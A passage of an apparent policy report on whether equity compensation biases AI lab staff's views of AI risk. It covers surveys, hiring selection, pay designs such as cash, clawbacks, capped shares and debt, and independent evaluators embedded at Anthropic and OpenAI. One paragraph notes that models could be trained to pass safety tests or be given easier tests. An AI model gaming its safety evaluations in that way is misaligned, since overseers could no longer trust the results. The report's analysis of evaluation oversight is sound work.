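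The Anthropic employee didn't conclude that staff should refuse equity. They argued that their colleagues hold far more stock than they do and want to fund similar causes, so someone with no shares would still have 99 per cent of the same altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed. They also said they never thought about their shares when arguing inside the company for something that would cost it money, and that the opinions of friends and colleagues influenced them much more.

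The argument about colleagues' shares seems right for someone who cares about the same causes as her colleagues, but it makes the problem look worse, because it implies that she would still be biased if she gave up all her own shares. The point about not noticing is weak because, as another participant replied, people can be influenced without being aware of it. The agents in the mock company sale, for example, badly underestimated their own bias.

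Another participant suggested that owning shares might help an employee argue for caution. Outsiders are more likely to trust a person with no stake, but colleagues may listen more closely to someone who would lose money too. That could make Hubinger more persuasive inside Anthropic than Coxon is now.

A selfless donor who did the calculation would usually still favour caution. On the earlier assumptions, a shared two-month delay would cost about 2.5 per cent of the company's value, or $3.9 billion of the $156 billion. The best global health charities save a life for roughly $5,000, so that money could save about 780,000 lives if they could use it all equally well, which is doubtful. Human extinction would kill more than eight billion people, so the delay would save more lives on average if it reduced the chance of extinction by one in 10,000, a tiny fraction of the risk that Hubinger estimates.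 But nobody can measure a reduction that small, and an employee attached to the good her shares will do could easily persuade herself that the delay would achieve nothing.

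## Surveys, and whether hiring explains employees' views better than equity

The views of a few outspoken people don't show what most lab employees think. Surveys of AI researchers show what comparable experts believe. If lab staff saw less danger than those experts do, the cause might be equity, but it might also be hiring, because people who think AI is too dangerous to build are unlikely to apply for jobs building it.

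### What AI researchers in general believe

The longest-running survey comes from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. According to the project's *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the survey had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The latest results came out in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. The Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

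The median respondent saw a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5 per cent in 2023. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent put the chance at 10 per cent or higher, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or higher. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent covers only extinction within a decade, so he is probably more worried than the typical respondent.

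Answers about timing depend heavily on the wording. Researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. An employee who expects "AGI" by 2029 may therefore disagree with the surveyed researchers only about definitions. Answers about extinction varied less with the wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that four versions of that question in 2023 gave similar results, with a median of 5 per cent on most and 10 per cent on one.

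In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and divided researchers are. In the summer of 2024 they invited 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers to answer broader questions. Their response rate of 7.6 per cent includes everyone who started the survey, but they analysed only 4,260 responses, or 4.3 per cent of those invited. Only 3 per cent named existential risk as their greatest worry, and 87 per cent thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks. These findings are compatible with AI Impacts' results, since someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe may still worry more about misuse that is already happening.

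The most recent figures on support for slowing AI development come from a small poll by the website Cybernews in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian article, reports that almost 40 per cent of 103 researchers wanted the most advanced development slowed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same poll, reports that more than half wanted it slowed or stopped.

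None of these surveys gives separate results for employees of the leading labs or relates people's answers to the shares they own. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts' sample probably contains too few lab researchers, because the labs now publish less. Nearly a quarter of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents worked outside universities and research organisations, but that group combines industry with government. The 272 experts in a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study also came from several sectors, and two worked for an Australian bank, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026).

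### Industry compared with universities

Two smaller studies group respondents by employer. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
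| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

People in industry were a little more likely than academics to call the risks overstated, but less likely to call safety work a waste of time. Judging by the published percentages, only about 14 respondents worked in industry, so either difference could easily be due to chance. Those respondents may not have worked at a leading lab. On catastrophic risk, the safety researchers differed from both groups far more than the two groups differed from each other. Most of these researchers came from a single AI safety fellowship, so they were probably worried about such risks before they started safety work.

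In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) distinguish lab employees from other researchers, but they interviewed only seven lab employees. They invited 182 researchers to an interview in 2025, and 25 agreed, including those seven, four former lab employees and nine academics. Most of the lab researchers saw a clear path to AI that can do AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

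Twenty of the 25 interviewees called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, and those who showed little concern were mostly academics. If owning equity led lab staff to deny the danger, we would expect them to show less concern than the academics.

Equity could still help explain employees' confidence in rapid progress, because that confidence also justifies a high share price. Some sceptical interviewees said that labs answer to investors and so have reason to exaggerate. Others said that "deep believers" leave universities for the labs, or that people inside the labs have repeatedly watched predicted obstacles disappear. Academics face pressure too. One said that anybody who raised such scenarios at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

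The interviewees disagreed about "red lines", fixed limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. A lab researcher feared that the limits might end up "banning future progress". Shareholders would welcome that objection, but a researcher at a nonprofit also preferred compulsory reporting to hard limits, so people can reach a similar view without owning shares in a lab.

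*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and other fields that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys. In the early results, summarised by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the median panellist expected much slower progress than the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, who predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. This compares survey answers with public statements that investors also hear. Executives have a reason to promise investors fast progress, but they also see new models before the panel does.

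Lab staff seem to differ from other researchers mainly in expecting faster progress. There is little evidence that they see less danger, though the data come from very few people.

### Who joins and who leaves

The AI Impacts figures show how much selection could affect the mix of views at labs, even if equity had no effect. Suppose that everyone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent or more refuses to work at a lab, and that everyone else is equally likely to join. Then 34 per cent of lab staff would put the chance at 10 per cent or more, compared with 51 per cent of all researchers.

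Some people become worried only after they join, and then leave. The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that several safety staff resigned from major labs in the months before September 2026. Each departure leaves the staff a little less worried on average, even if no one who stays has changed their mind.

Labs also choose among applicants. According to Weinberg, Dario Amodei told investors shortly before the listing that Anthropic had looked for people "oriented toward the public benefit" and had been very disciplined about turning down talented people who didn't fit its culture. He was selling shares, so he had reason to make the company sound principled, but the policy is plausible.

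Hiring for fit with Anthropic's mission probably selects for two beliefs: that AI is dangerous, and that Anthropic should build it. Someone who held only the first would fit in poorly. The second also favours the share price, so an outsider could easily mistake it for an effect of owning shares.

Selection can also make a workforce more worried than other researchers. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Shane Legg ended his 2008 doctoral thesis with a warning about superintelligent machines, two years before he co-founded DeepMind. Several former employees told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. The founders held that view before they had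 any Anthropic shares.

Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. Many also belonged to the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do the most good. But at least 82 per cent of Anthropic's staff have joined since the end of 2024. Weinberg describes the later recruits as having more typical technology backgrounds and business ambitions, and Anthropic plans to hire more salespeople.

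Three former employees and two other people who know the company told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision. If newer staff turn out to care less about safety, their shares may not be the reason, because many of them were never part of the safety movement.

Equity may have contributed to this change, though. People who joined Anthropic in 2022 were accepting shares in a small company with almost no sales, while applicants in 2026 could read in the newspapers how rich its staff had become. Large equity grants attract people who want them, so how the labs pay partly determines who joins.

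International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, as saying that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while at Anthropic the stakes are "well-understood". Staff at both companies held valuable private shares, so equity can't easily explain the difference, and hiring and culture are better candidates. But this is one man's impression, and he spent only four months at Anthropic.

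### Different causes, same survey result

Even a perfect survey of lab staff on a single day couldn't separate selection from incentive. A lab might start with half its staff worried about the dangers of AI and half confident, then hire nobody for three years. In one scenario, 20 per cent of the worried staff and 5 per cent of the confident staff leave each year, and nobody changes their mind. In another, nobody leaves, but 10 per cent of the worried staff become confident each year because of their shares. In a third, both happen.

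| What happens over three years | Staff who are worried at the end | Originally worried staff, still employed, who have become confident |
|---|---|---|
| Only departures | 37% | none |
| Only changes of mind | 36% | 27% |
| Both | 27% | 31% |

The first two versions give almost the same result in a survey taken at the end. Only a study that followed the same people over time could distinguish them.

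### The same person before and after joining

If equity changes beliefs, a researcher should become less worried, or more confident in her lab, after she joins and receives shares. If selection explains lab employees' views, she should have held much the same views before she joined.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel could provide such data. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes an eighth round of questions to the panel, in April and May 2026. If some members have moved to labs, the institute could compare their forecasts before and after the move, but no one has published such a comparison. Probably only a handful of the 339 members have moved, too few for a firm result.

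AI Impacts finds its survey respondents through recent publications, so a change between rounds may come from different people answering. Researchers could also collect what lab employees wrote about AI before they joined, though this would miss the many who wrote nothing.

The founders are the best-documented cases. They warned of catastrophe before they had shares and still do, so equity hasn't removed their concern, although it may have made them more optimistic about their own companies. Coxon's case adds a little evidence from the end of employment. akrolsmir's copy of the July letter on pacing AI shows that he signed it under his own name six weeks before he resigned, so his worry didn't begin when he gave up his Anthropic equity.

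This test has a serious weakness, because joining a lab also gives a researcher new information. She sees unreleased models and hears different arguments. A better comparison group would be people who gain similar access but receive no shares, such as outside evaluators working inside the labs.

### People hired a few months apart

Anthropic's rising share price made some employees much richer than colleagues who joined slightly later. A $1 million stock grant at the early 2025 price of $5.61 would have been worth $14.8 million at the listing, ignoring the cost of exercising options. A grant of the same value at the late summer price of $14.10 would have been worth $5.9 million. The two employees probably joined for similar reasons, so if the first now sees less danger than the second, her larger stake is a plausible cause.

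A study would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as small as the one between the debaters' factual beliefs, which was about a quarter of a standard deviation. Anthropic has grown by roughly 200 people a month since the end of 2024, so groups hired over five or six weeks would be large enough if nearly everyone answered. Comparing employees who hold $14.8 million in equity with those who hold $5.9 million might take more people, because both groups own a lot. Anthropic knows every grant date and could link the dates to an anonymous survey, but it has published no such study.

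Comparing the earliest employees with the newest is easier but much less informative. Weinberg writes that many early employees, who have gained the most from their shares, have grown increasingly alarmed about AI. That counts against the idea that great wealth generally makes people stop worrying. But many of them joined because they were worried, and they might be even more alarmed if they owned no shares.

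### One company's stock or a diversified portfolio

If concentrated stock discourages concern, researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta, who can diversify more easily, should be more willing than staff at Anthropic and OpenAI to call for slower AI development.

The July letter suggests the opposite. At least a tenth of Anthropic's staff signed it, while Google's 191 signatories are equal to less than a tenth of DeepMind's headcount alone. But Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Anthropic had spent years hiring people who would agree with it. The comparison shows that employer and recruitment can easily outweigh any effect of concentrated stock, but not how large that effect is.

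Private conversations seem to have been similar across the companies. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports conversations with a dozen employees after Coxon resigned. One at Anthropic wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." Researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Google reacted similarly, and six of the dozen said that some staff were urging executives to pause. But employees worried enough to talk to a reporter may have similar views wherever they work.

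A useful comparison would match people across labs who do the same job and held similar views before they joined. No published study has done this.

### Before and after a sale

If shares bias beliefs, employees should become more worried, or at least more candid, after they have sold a large part of their holdings.

Two news reports give a rough picture of employees' views in the months around Anthropic's listing. The dozen employees described private alarm in September. On 24 November, five days after trading began, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources on similar fears in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. According to Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI*, the report said that many employees no longer think their companies can safely release their best internal models, and that some of the debate is about whether to train new ones at all.

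This suggests that many people can hold large stakes and still have serious fears. It isn't evidence that selling shares made anyone more worried, because the concern was there before Anthropic listed, its staff could sell only a tenth of their holdings in the first days, and OpenAI hadn't listed.

A better opportunity will come in early 2027, when most Anthropic employees can sell many more of their shares. If OpenAI is still private then, its staff could serve as a comparison group. Suppose the share of staff who want a slowdown rises from 50 to 60 per cent at Anthropic and from 40 to 44 per cent at OpenAI over the same months. The estimated effect of being able to sell would be (60 − 50) − (44 − 40), or 6 percentage points. The subtraction removes the effect of news that worries everyone equally, but not the effect of an accident at one lab.

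The survey would have to follow people who leave, because if cash allows the most worried employees to resign, concern among Anthropic's remaining staff would fall even though nobody had become less worried. The survey would also have to be anonymous, because public warnings are hard to interpret. Some people dismissed Hubinger's as "fear marketing" before the listing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

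Another possible comparison is between staff who had just met the two-year service requirement for OpenAI's October 2025 sale and those who had just missed it. But OpenAI had only 770 employees in November 2023, so not many people can have joined close to the cutoff.

### How equity and selection reinforce each other

In the imaginary lab, 27 per cent of the initially worried staff changed their minds when nobody left. When people could leave, 31 per cent of the initially worried staff who remained had changed their minds, because employees who become confident are also more likely to stay. Equity that shifts a few people's beliefs therefore affects the workforce's overall views more than those changes of mind would alone.

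Unvested shares also give employees who are optimistic about the lab more reason to stay, so over several years the lab keeps the people who believe in it most. Suppose two employees each have $10 million in unvested shares. One expects the shares to double before they vest and the other expects them to halve, so staying is worth $20 million to the first and $5 million to the second. An outside offer worth $8 million would attract only the second.

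In most industries, those people would be optimists about the company. At an AI lab, someone can expect the shares to rise sharply because AI is becoming powerful, and be frightened for the same reason. Equity gives little reason to stay to someone who thinks AI is overrated, or who expects disaster before she can spend the money. It gives the strongest reason to people who expect rapid progress and a tolerable outcome, who are also the most likely to think their lab should keep going.

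They then interview the next applicants, decide whom to promote and shape internal debate. Money can strengthen one side without persuading anyone, as in medicine, where companies tend to pay experts who already agree with them. A newcomer with doubts finds few colleagues who share them, which makes it easier to drop the doubts and more attractive to leave.

Equity can also slow this process. A worried researcher who would otherwise resign may stay for her next vesting date and spend another year arguing for caution. If her lab stopped granting unvested shares, she might leave before her more confident colleagues.

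## Ways of paying staff that would weaken the conflict

Suppose an employee who evaluates the safety of a lab's new models holds $10 million of the lab's shares. If she recommends a delay, the lab agrees, and the share price falls by 10 per cent, she loses $1 million. The lab could reduce that loss by changing the form of her pay or when she can sell her shares, or it could have someone it doesn't employ evaluate the models.

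### Cash for the people who judge safety

In 2024 Adam Scholl, who writes about AI safety, proposed the simplest change, which was for labs to avoid the conflict of interest by paying risk evaluators in cash. He pointed out that the labs paid nearly all their staff substantially in equity, including the people who decide whether a model is safe to build or release. An evaluator paid in cash would lose nothing if the share price fell, though she could still lose her job.

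People who discussed the proposal online first brought up its cost. One estimated that mid-level researchers earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity, so paying a thousand of them entirely in cash would take nearly $600 million more a year. But few employees evaluate risks, and paying 50 of them this way would take about $28 million more a year, less than Anthropic took in every four hours in the third quarter of 2026.

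Cash pay is hard to make attractive to evaluators because they would give up a chance of great wealth. An evaluator who took $1 million in cash in 2024 would have seen colleagues' option grants of the same size grow into about $66 million of stock. If the lab promised to make up the difference, her pay would depend on the share price again. Some of the best candidates would probably choose another job at the same lab.

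Another participant thought shares could make an evaluator more persuasive. When she recommends a delay that costs her $1 million, colleagues can see that she means it, and they may accept the decision more readily from someone who is losing money with them. Someone replied that a lab should act on an estimate of risk regardless of how much money the person who made it stands to lose. That seems right as an ideal, but labs may fall short of it. The participant who made the argument for shares still favoured cash.

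A lab would also have to decide who counts as an evaluator. A rule that covered only testers would leave out the founders and executives, whose decisions money is most likely to affect.

In 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude. He had written that technology like Anthropic's had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. Scholl asked him why he felt comfortable taking equity, given that he might have to conclude that further training or deployment was unsafe.

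Carlsmith agreed that equity could bias his judgment and give him a plain reason to want something that was bad for the world. He wrote that refusing it would do much to solve the problem, though a cash salary can also make people afraid to cause trouble. But the sum was too large to turn down casually. He wanted to give some of it away, and he also mentioned security, the freedom to fund his own projects and perhaps having children. He decided to accept the equity for now and reconsider later.

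Carlsmith also distinguished between policies that people tend to confuse. A lab could pay everyone in cash, or pay only its safety staff in cash while keeping their total pay the same. If it did neither, safety staff could refuse their equity, but they would then earn much less than colleagues who make models more powerful. He expected that to drive away researchers who care about both safety and money.

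His answer is unusually candid, but his plan requires him to judge later, while still a shareholder, whether his shares are affecting his judgment. Changing one's mind later also costs more if the shares have risen, and Anthropic's share price rose almost sixfold between late summer 2025 and the listing.

No leading lab is publicly known to pay its evaluators only in cash, and the labs' job advertisements offer equity to safety staff as they do to other staff.

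### Selling early

An evaluator who already has shares can sell some of them and buy something else. If she moves $8 million of her $10 million into an index fund, a 10 per cent fall in the shares she keeps costs her $200,000. The fund may fall too, since it holds other AI companies. If it fell by 0.5 per cent, as a Nasdaq fund did on the Monday after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, she would lose another $40,000.

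The FDA committee votes offer weak support for diversifying, because members who also had ties to a sponsor's competitors showed no clear bias.

The labs have made it hard for staff to sell their equity. Elizabeth Barnes, the founder of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote that she would have sold her OpenAI equity sooner, but OpenAI offered only occasional chances to sell and didn't let her donate it or give it to a colleague. At Anthropic, an evaluator who sold the maximum allowed on the first day of trading would still lose $900,000 from a 10 per cent fall in the share price. After the annual results in early 2027, she could reduce that loss to $550,000.

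A private lab could let evaluators sell first in its tender offers, and a lab that goes public could exempt them from the lock-up. The public lab would have to sell their shares automatically as they vest, because an evaluator who chose when to sell could profit from a flaw that only she knew about. Tax is also an obstacle to selling, because lab staff don't get the relief that American law gives federal officials who must sell assets because of a conflict of interest. Those officials can postpone capital gains tax if they reinvest in government bonds or diversified funds.

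Some politicians use a blind trust, in which a trustee manages their assets without telling them what the trust holds. An evaluator who put $10 million of her lab's shares into one would start out knowing what it held. The trust would weaken her conflict of interest only once the trustee had sold most of the shares and she could be sure of it. Even then, it would have little advantage over a sale she made herself, except that she couldn't time the sales or buy the shares back.

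Staff at Google DeepMind and Meta can already diversify as their shares vest. Neither company designed its pay for this purpose, and neither pay arrangement requires staff to sell.

### Deferral and clawback

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators made banks defer part of senior staff's bonuses for several years, so that the bank could cancel the money if a decision turned out badly. At a lab, deferral alone would make the evaluator's problem worse. She would still lose $1 million on paper after recommending a delay, and she would have to wait longer to diversify. Deferral helps only when combined with a clawback, so that she would lose money if she approved a model that later proved dangerous.

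Suppose she can't sell any of her $10 million for four years, and the lab will cancel all of it if a model she approved fails badly in that time. If a release has a 10 per cent chance of such a failure, and any failure has a 70 per cent chance of coming to light within four years, approving the release costs her $700,000 on average (10% × 70% × $10 million). Recommending a delay costs her $1 million, so she still has a reason to approve. Approving becomes the more expensive choice once the chance of failure exceeds about 14 per cent. Without the clawback, if a failure halved the share price, that threshold would be about 29 per cent.

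British regulators studied how long harm from bank staff's decisions took to emerge. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025) reports that 70 per cent of bad outcomes in recent years came to light within four years, but less than half within three. The regulators used this to justify loosening the rules on bonuses. According to the Authority's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025), the most senior bankers used to wait up to eight years for their full bonus and now wait four. Banks can also pay out part of it from the first year.

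Banks must now hold back 40 per cent of a bonus up to £660,000 and 60 per cent of anything above that. On a £1 million bonus, they must hold back £468,000, compared with £600,000 under the old rule. Banks had complained that the stricter rules made it hard to compete for staff, and a lab that deferred pay for longer than its rivals would have the same trouble. The regulators accept that more problems may now emerge after banks have paid out the full bonus, but they expect banks to freeze payments to anyone under investigation.

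The evidence on clawbacks is mixed. Lilian Chan and colleagues found in 2012 that American companies that adopted them voluntarily had to correct their accounts less often afterwards. In 2015 the same researchers reported that managers had switched to making profits look better through business decisions that are harder to punish, such as cutting research spending. In a theoretical model by Florian Hoffmann, Roman Inderst and Marcus Opp (2022), moderate deferral can make bankers manage risk more carefully, but very strict rules backfire because banks redesign the rest of the pay package around them.

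A lab could also use a clawback against its critics, as OpenAI threatened to do in its exit agreement. A safety clawback would need a narrow definition of failure and someone outside management to apply it. Otherwise, executives could press an evaluator to approve a release and then blame her for it.

As a company listed on Nasdaq, Anthropic must recover some of its executives' incentive pay if it has to correct its accounts. No leading lab is known to claw back equity after a safety failure.

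### Pay that behaves like debt

A lender gains nothing when a company's value doubles but loses money if the company can't repay. Edmans and Liu (2011) therefore argue in *Inside Debt* that companies should pay managers partly in the company's own debt, for example through pensions that it might be unable to honour. Edmans and Liu (2010) mention that AIG, the insurer the American government rescued in 2008, had recently adopted a similar idea.

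If a lab owed the evaluator $10 million in five years instead of giving her shares, a 10 per cent fall in the share price would cost her nothing, because the lab could still pay. If an accident left the lab able to pay only 40 per cent of its debts, she would receive $4 million.

A simpler contract would pay her a $10 million bonus provided the lab stayed solvent. Edmans and Liu prefer debt because the bonus is worth nothing if the company fails, no matter how much of its value is left. Once failure looks certain, a manager with the bonus has no reason to limit the damage, whereas a manager who holds debt recovers more if she saves more of the company. They don't recommend paying managers only in debt, or even in equal parts debt and equity, because in most cases managers need more equity than that to motivate them to work hard.

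Studies of executives generally support the theory. Chenyang Wei and David Yermack found that when American companies first had to disclose their chief executives' pensions and deferred pay in 2007, bond prices rose and share prices fell at the companies where these were large. Investors evidently expected those executives to take fewer risks. *Inside Debt and the Design of Corporate Contract* (Anantharaman, Fang and Gong, 2011) examines whether lenders take such pay into account when they set their terms. But cautious people may prefer employers that offer good pensions, so the pay may not cause the caution. The law professor Kelli Alces argues that paying executives in debt is inefficient, partly because it adjusts their incentives poorly as a company changes.

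Ordinary debt would be too weak a deterrent at a lab as valuable as Anthropic. An accident that halved its value would leave a company worth about $750 billion, which could probably still pay its debts, so the evaluator would lose nothing. To deter her from approving a dangerous model, the lab would need a contract that cut her $10 million after a defined safety incident, even if the company stayed solvent. No contract can deter anyone from taking a risk of human extinction by threatening to pay them less afterwards. No leading lab is known to pay staff this way.

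### Bonuses for safety

A lab could instead leave the evaluator's shares alone and pay her a bonus for good safety work. To offset the $1 million she loses from a justified delay, it might pay her $1 million whenever she finds a serious flaw that other experts confirm. But this would give her a reason to call minor flaws serious. A bonus for every year without an incident would be worse, because she could earn it by not reporting incidents.

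Such measures have failed in the oil industry. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig owned by Transocean, killed 11 people and caused an enormous oil spill. Transocean still told shareholders that it had achieved its best year ever for safety, and paid its executives bonuses that depended partly on the number and potential severity of its accidents. After a public outcry, several of them gave the safety bonus to a fund for the victims' families. The measure counted many small injuries, so one disaster barely changed it. Before an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, BP had similarly relied heavily on injury rates, which are a poor guide to whether a refinery might blow up.

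A lab that rewarded staff for models that pass safety tests would have the same problem. Researchers could train a model to pass the tests, choose easier tests or stop looking for problems once it had passed. Catastrophes are rare, so a lab can't reward people for avoiding them until it's too late to matter. One participant in the discussion of Scholl's proposal suggested paying evaluators nothing until events proved them right and then giving them a huge prize, but only people who were already rich could afford to take that job.

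Bonuses probably work better when a board judges someone's conduct than when a formula counts incidents. Microsoft said in 2024 that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on the board's assessment of their work on cybersecurity. But a board that answers to shareholders may be reluctant to reward an executive for an expensive delay. None of the leading labs has announced a comparable bonus for AI safety.

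### A cap on gains

A cap on what shares can pay removes the reward for growth above the cap. Suppose the evaluator's shares would be worth $15 million without a cap, but can pay her no more than $10 million. If the uncapped value fell by 10 per cent, to $13.5 million, she would still receive $10 million.

A cap also makes gambles unattractive, the opposite of an option's effect. In the earlier example, a rushed product was equally likely to raise an $83 share to $120 or cut it to $30, so an ordinary shareholder lost $8 a share on average. Someone whose shares were capped at $83 would lose $26.50 a share on average, because she would bear the whole fall but gain nothing from the rise.

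OpenAI introduced a cap on returns in 2019, when it created a company controlled by its nonprofit. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI presented the cap mainly as a way to share the profits of AGI, which it thought could be enormous, not as a way to make its staff more cautious.

A cap this high has little effect on the incentives of anyone whose shares are worth far less. If the evaluator's shares were worth $10 million and capped at $100 million, she would still lose close to the full $1 million if their value fell by 10 per cent. OpenAI had its cap in force when it released ChatGPT and GPT-4 and set off much of the present race.

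OpenAI removed its cap on returns when it restructured in October 2025. Sam Altman had told staff in May that the cap made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not with many strong competitors. OpenAI also needed to raise vast sums, and investors prefer unlimited returns. A lab could cap returns only on its employees' shares, but its best staff could then leave for a rival without a cap.

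### Vesting after a resignation

All these designs deal with the moment when the evaluator gives her advice. If the lab ignores it and she wants to resign, she faces a bigger loss, because her whole $10 million is unvested and she would forfeit it. A lab could promise that anyone who resigned over safety would keep vesting equity as if they had stayed.

Companies commonly make such exceptions for employees who retire or become disabled, but those events are easy to verify. A researcher leaving for a better offer from a rival could claim that she was leaving over safety. The lab could ask for a written warning to the board before the resignation, or let an independent panel judge each claim. It could also exclude people who join a competitor within a year, which would deter false claims but punish a sincere critic who moved to a lab she thought safer.

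Letting shares continue to vest after staff leave wouldn't remove the bias from owning them, since a researcher with $10 million in shares would still lose $1 million if the price fell 10 per cent. It might also lead worried researchers to leave sooner. No leading lab is known to offer continued vesting.

The table shows how each pay design would affect the evaluator if the lab delayed a release on her advice, and if it released a model she had approved and an accident then halved the lab's value.

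| Her $10 million | Lost after a delay (price down 10%) | Lost after an accident (value halved) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares | $1 million | $5 million |
| Cash | nothing | nothing |
| 80% sold and diversified | about $200,000 | about $1 million |
| Deferred shares with clawback | $1 million | up to $10 million |
| Debt owed by the lab | nothing | nothing if the lab can still pay |
| Shares plus $1 million for a confirmed flaw | nothing if experts confirm the flaw | $5 million |
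| Shares worth $15 million, capped at $10 million | nothing | $2.5 million |
| Unvested shares that survive resignation | $1 million | $5 million |

Paying staff in cash instead of equity removes the financial reward for caution as well as the penalty. That is probably acceptable for someone whose job is to find dangers and who could die from the worst of them. It would make less sense for a chief executive, who also has to keep the company going.

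### Evaluators outside the company

Auditors may not own shares in the companies they audit, and a lab can apply the same principle by having outsiders who own none of its stock evaluate its models. These evaluators lose nothing when a delay lowers the share price, but they may have other reasons to please the lab.

METR takes no money from AI companies, refuses donations from employees of the leading labs, and discloses any conflict of interest it can't remove. Foundations, individuals and a British government institute pay for most of its work. But it accepts a great deal of free model use from the companies it evaluates. Barnes adds in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at the labs, so it faces the same difficulty as a lab that pays its evaluators in cash.

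Apollo Research, another evaluator, charges the labs a market price. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) states that Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the result, takes no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and keeps staff off evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest. A paid evaluator may still soften its findings to win the next contract. METR has no fee to lose, but a lab could stop giving it access.

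A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that who pays matters a great deal. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran it with the state's environmental regulator. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random half of the factories, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports that these auditors were far less likely to pass a factory falsely, and that the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much central payment alone achieved. Pollution is also much easier to measure than the danger of an AI model.

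The labs have not gone that far. In September 2026 Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators inside Anthropic, and Altman made a similar promise of "employee-like access". Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic would pay for the work itself, though it said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and a group of evaluators wrote an open letter against such commercial ties.

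METR's arrangement with Anthropic is stronger. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators "shouldn't hold equity in the company they're evaluating", a standard that nearly all of Anthropic's own safety staff would fail. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legal advice and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public.

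Evaluators had to bargain for such terms. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control in early October over what was published. Anthropic said this didn't describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

According to Clubic's French article *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks but admits the comparison is imperfect. One large difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away.

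In November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire to carry out embedded assessments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI often approves the teams' members and decides which employees they may speak to. A critic told NPR that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that their access falls short of Altman's promise.

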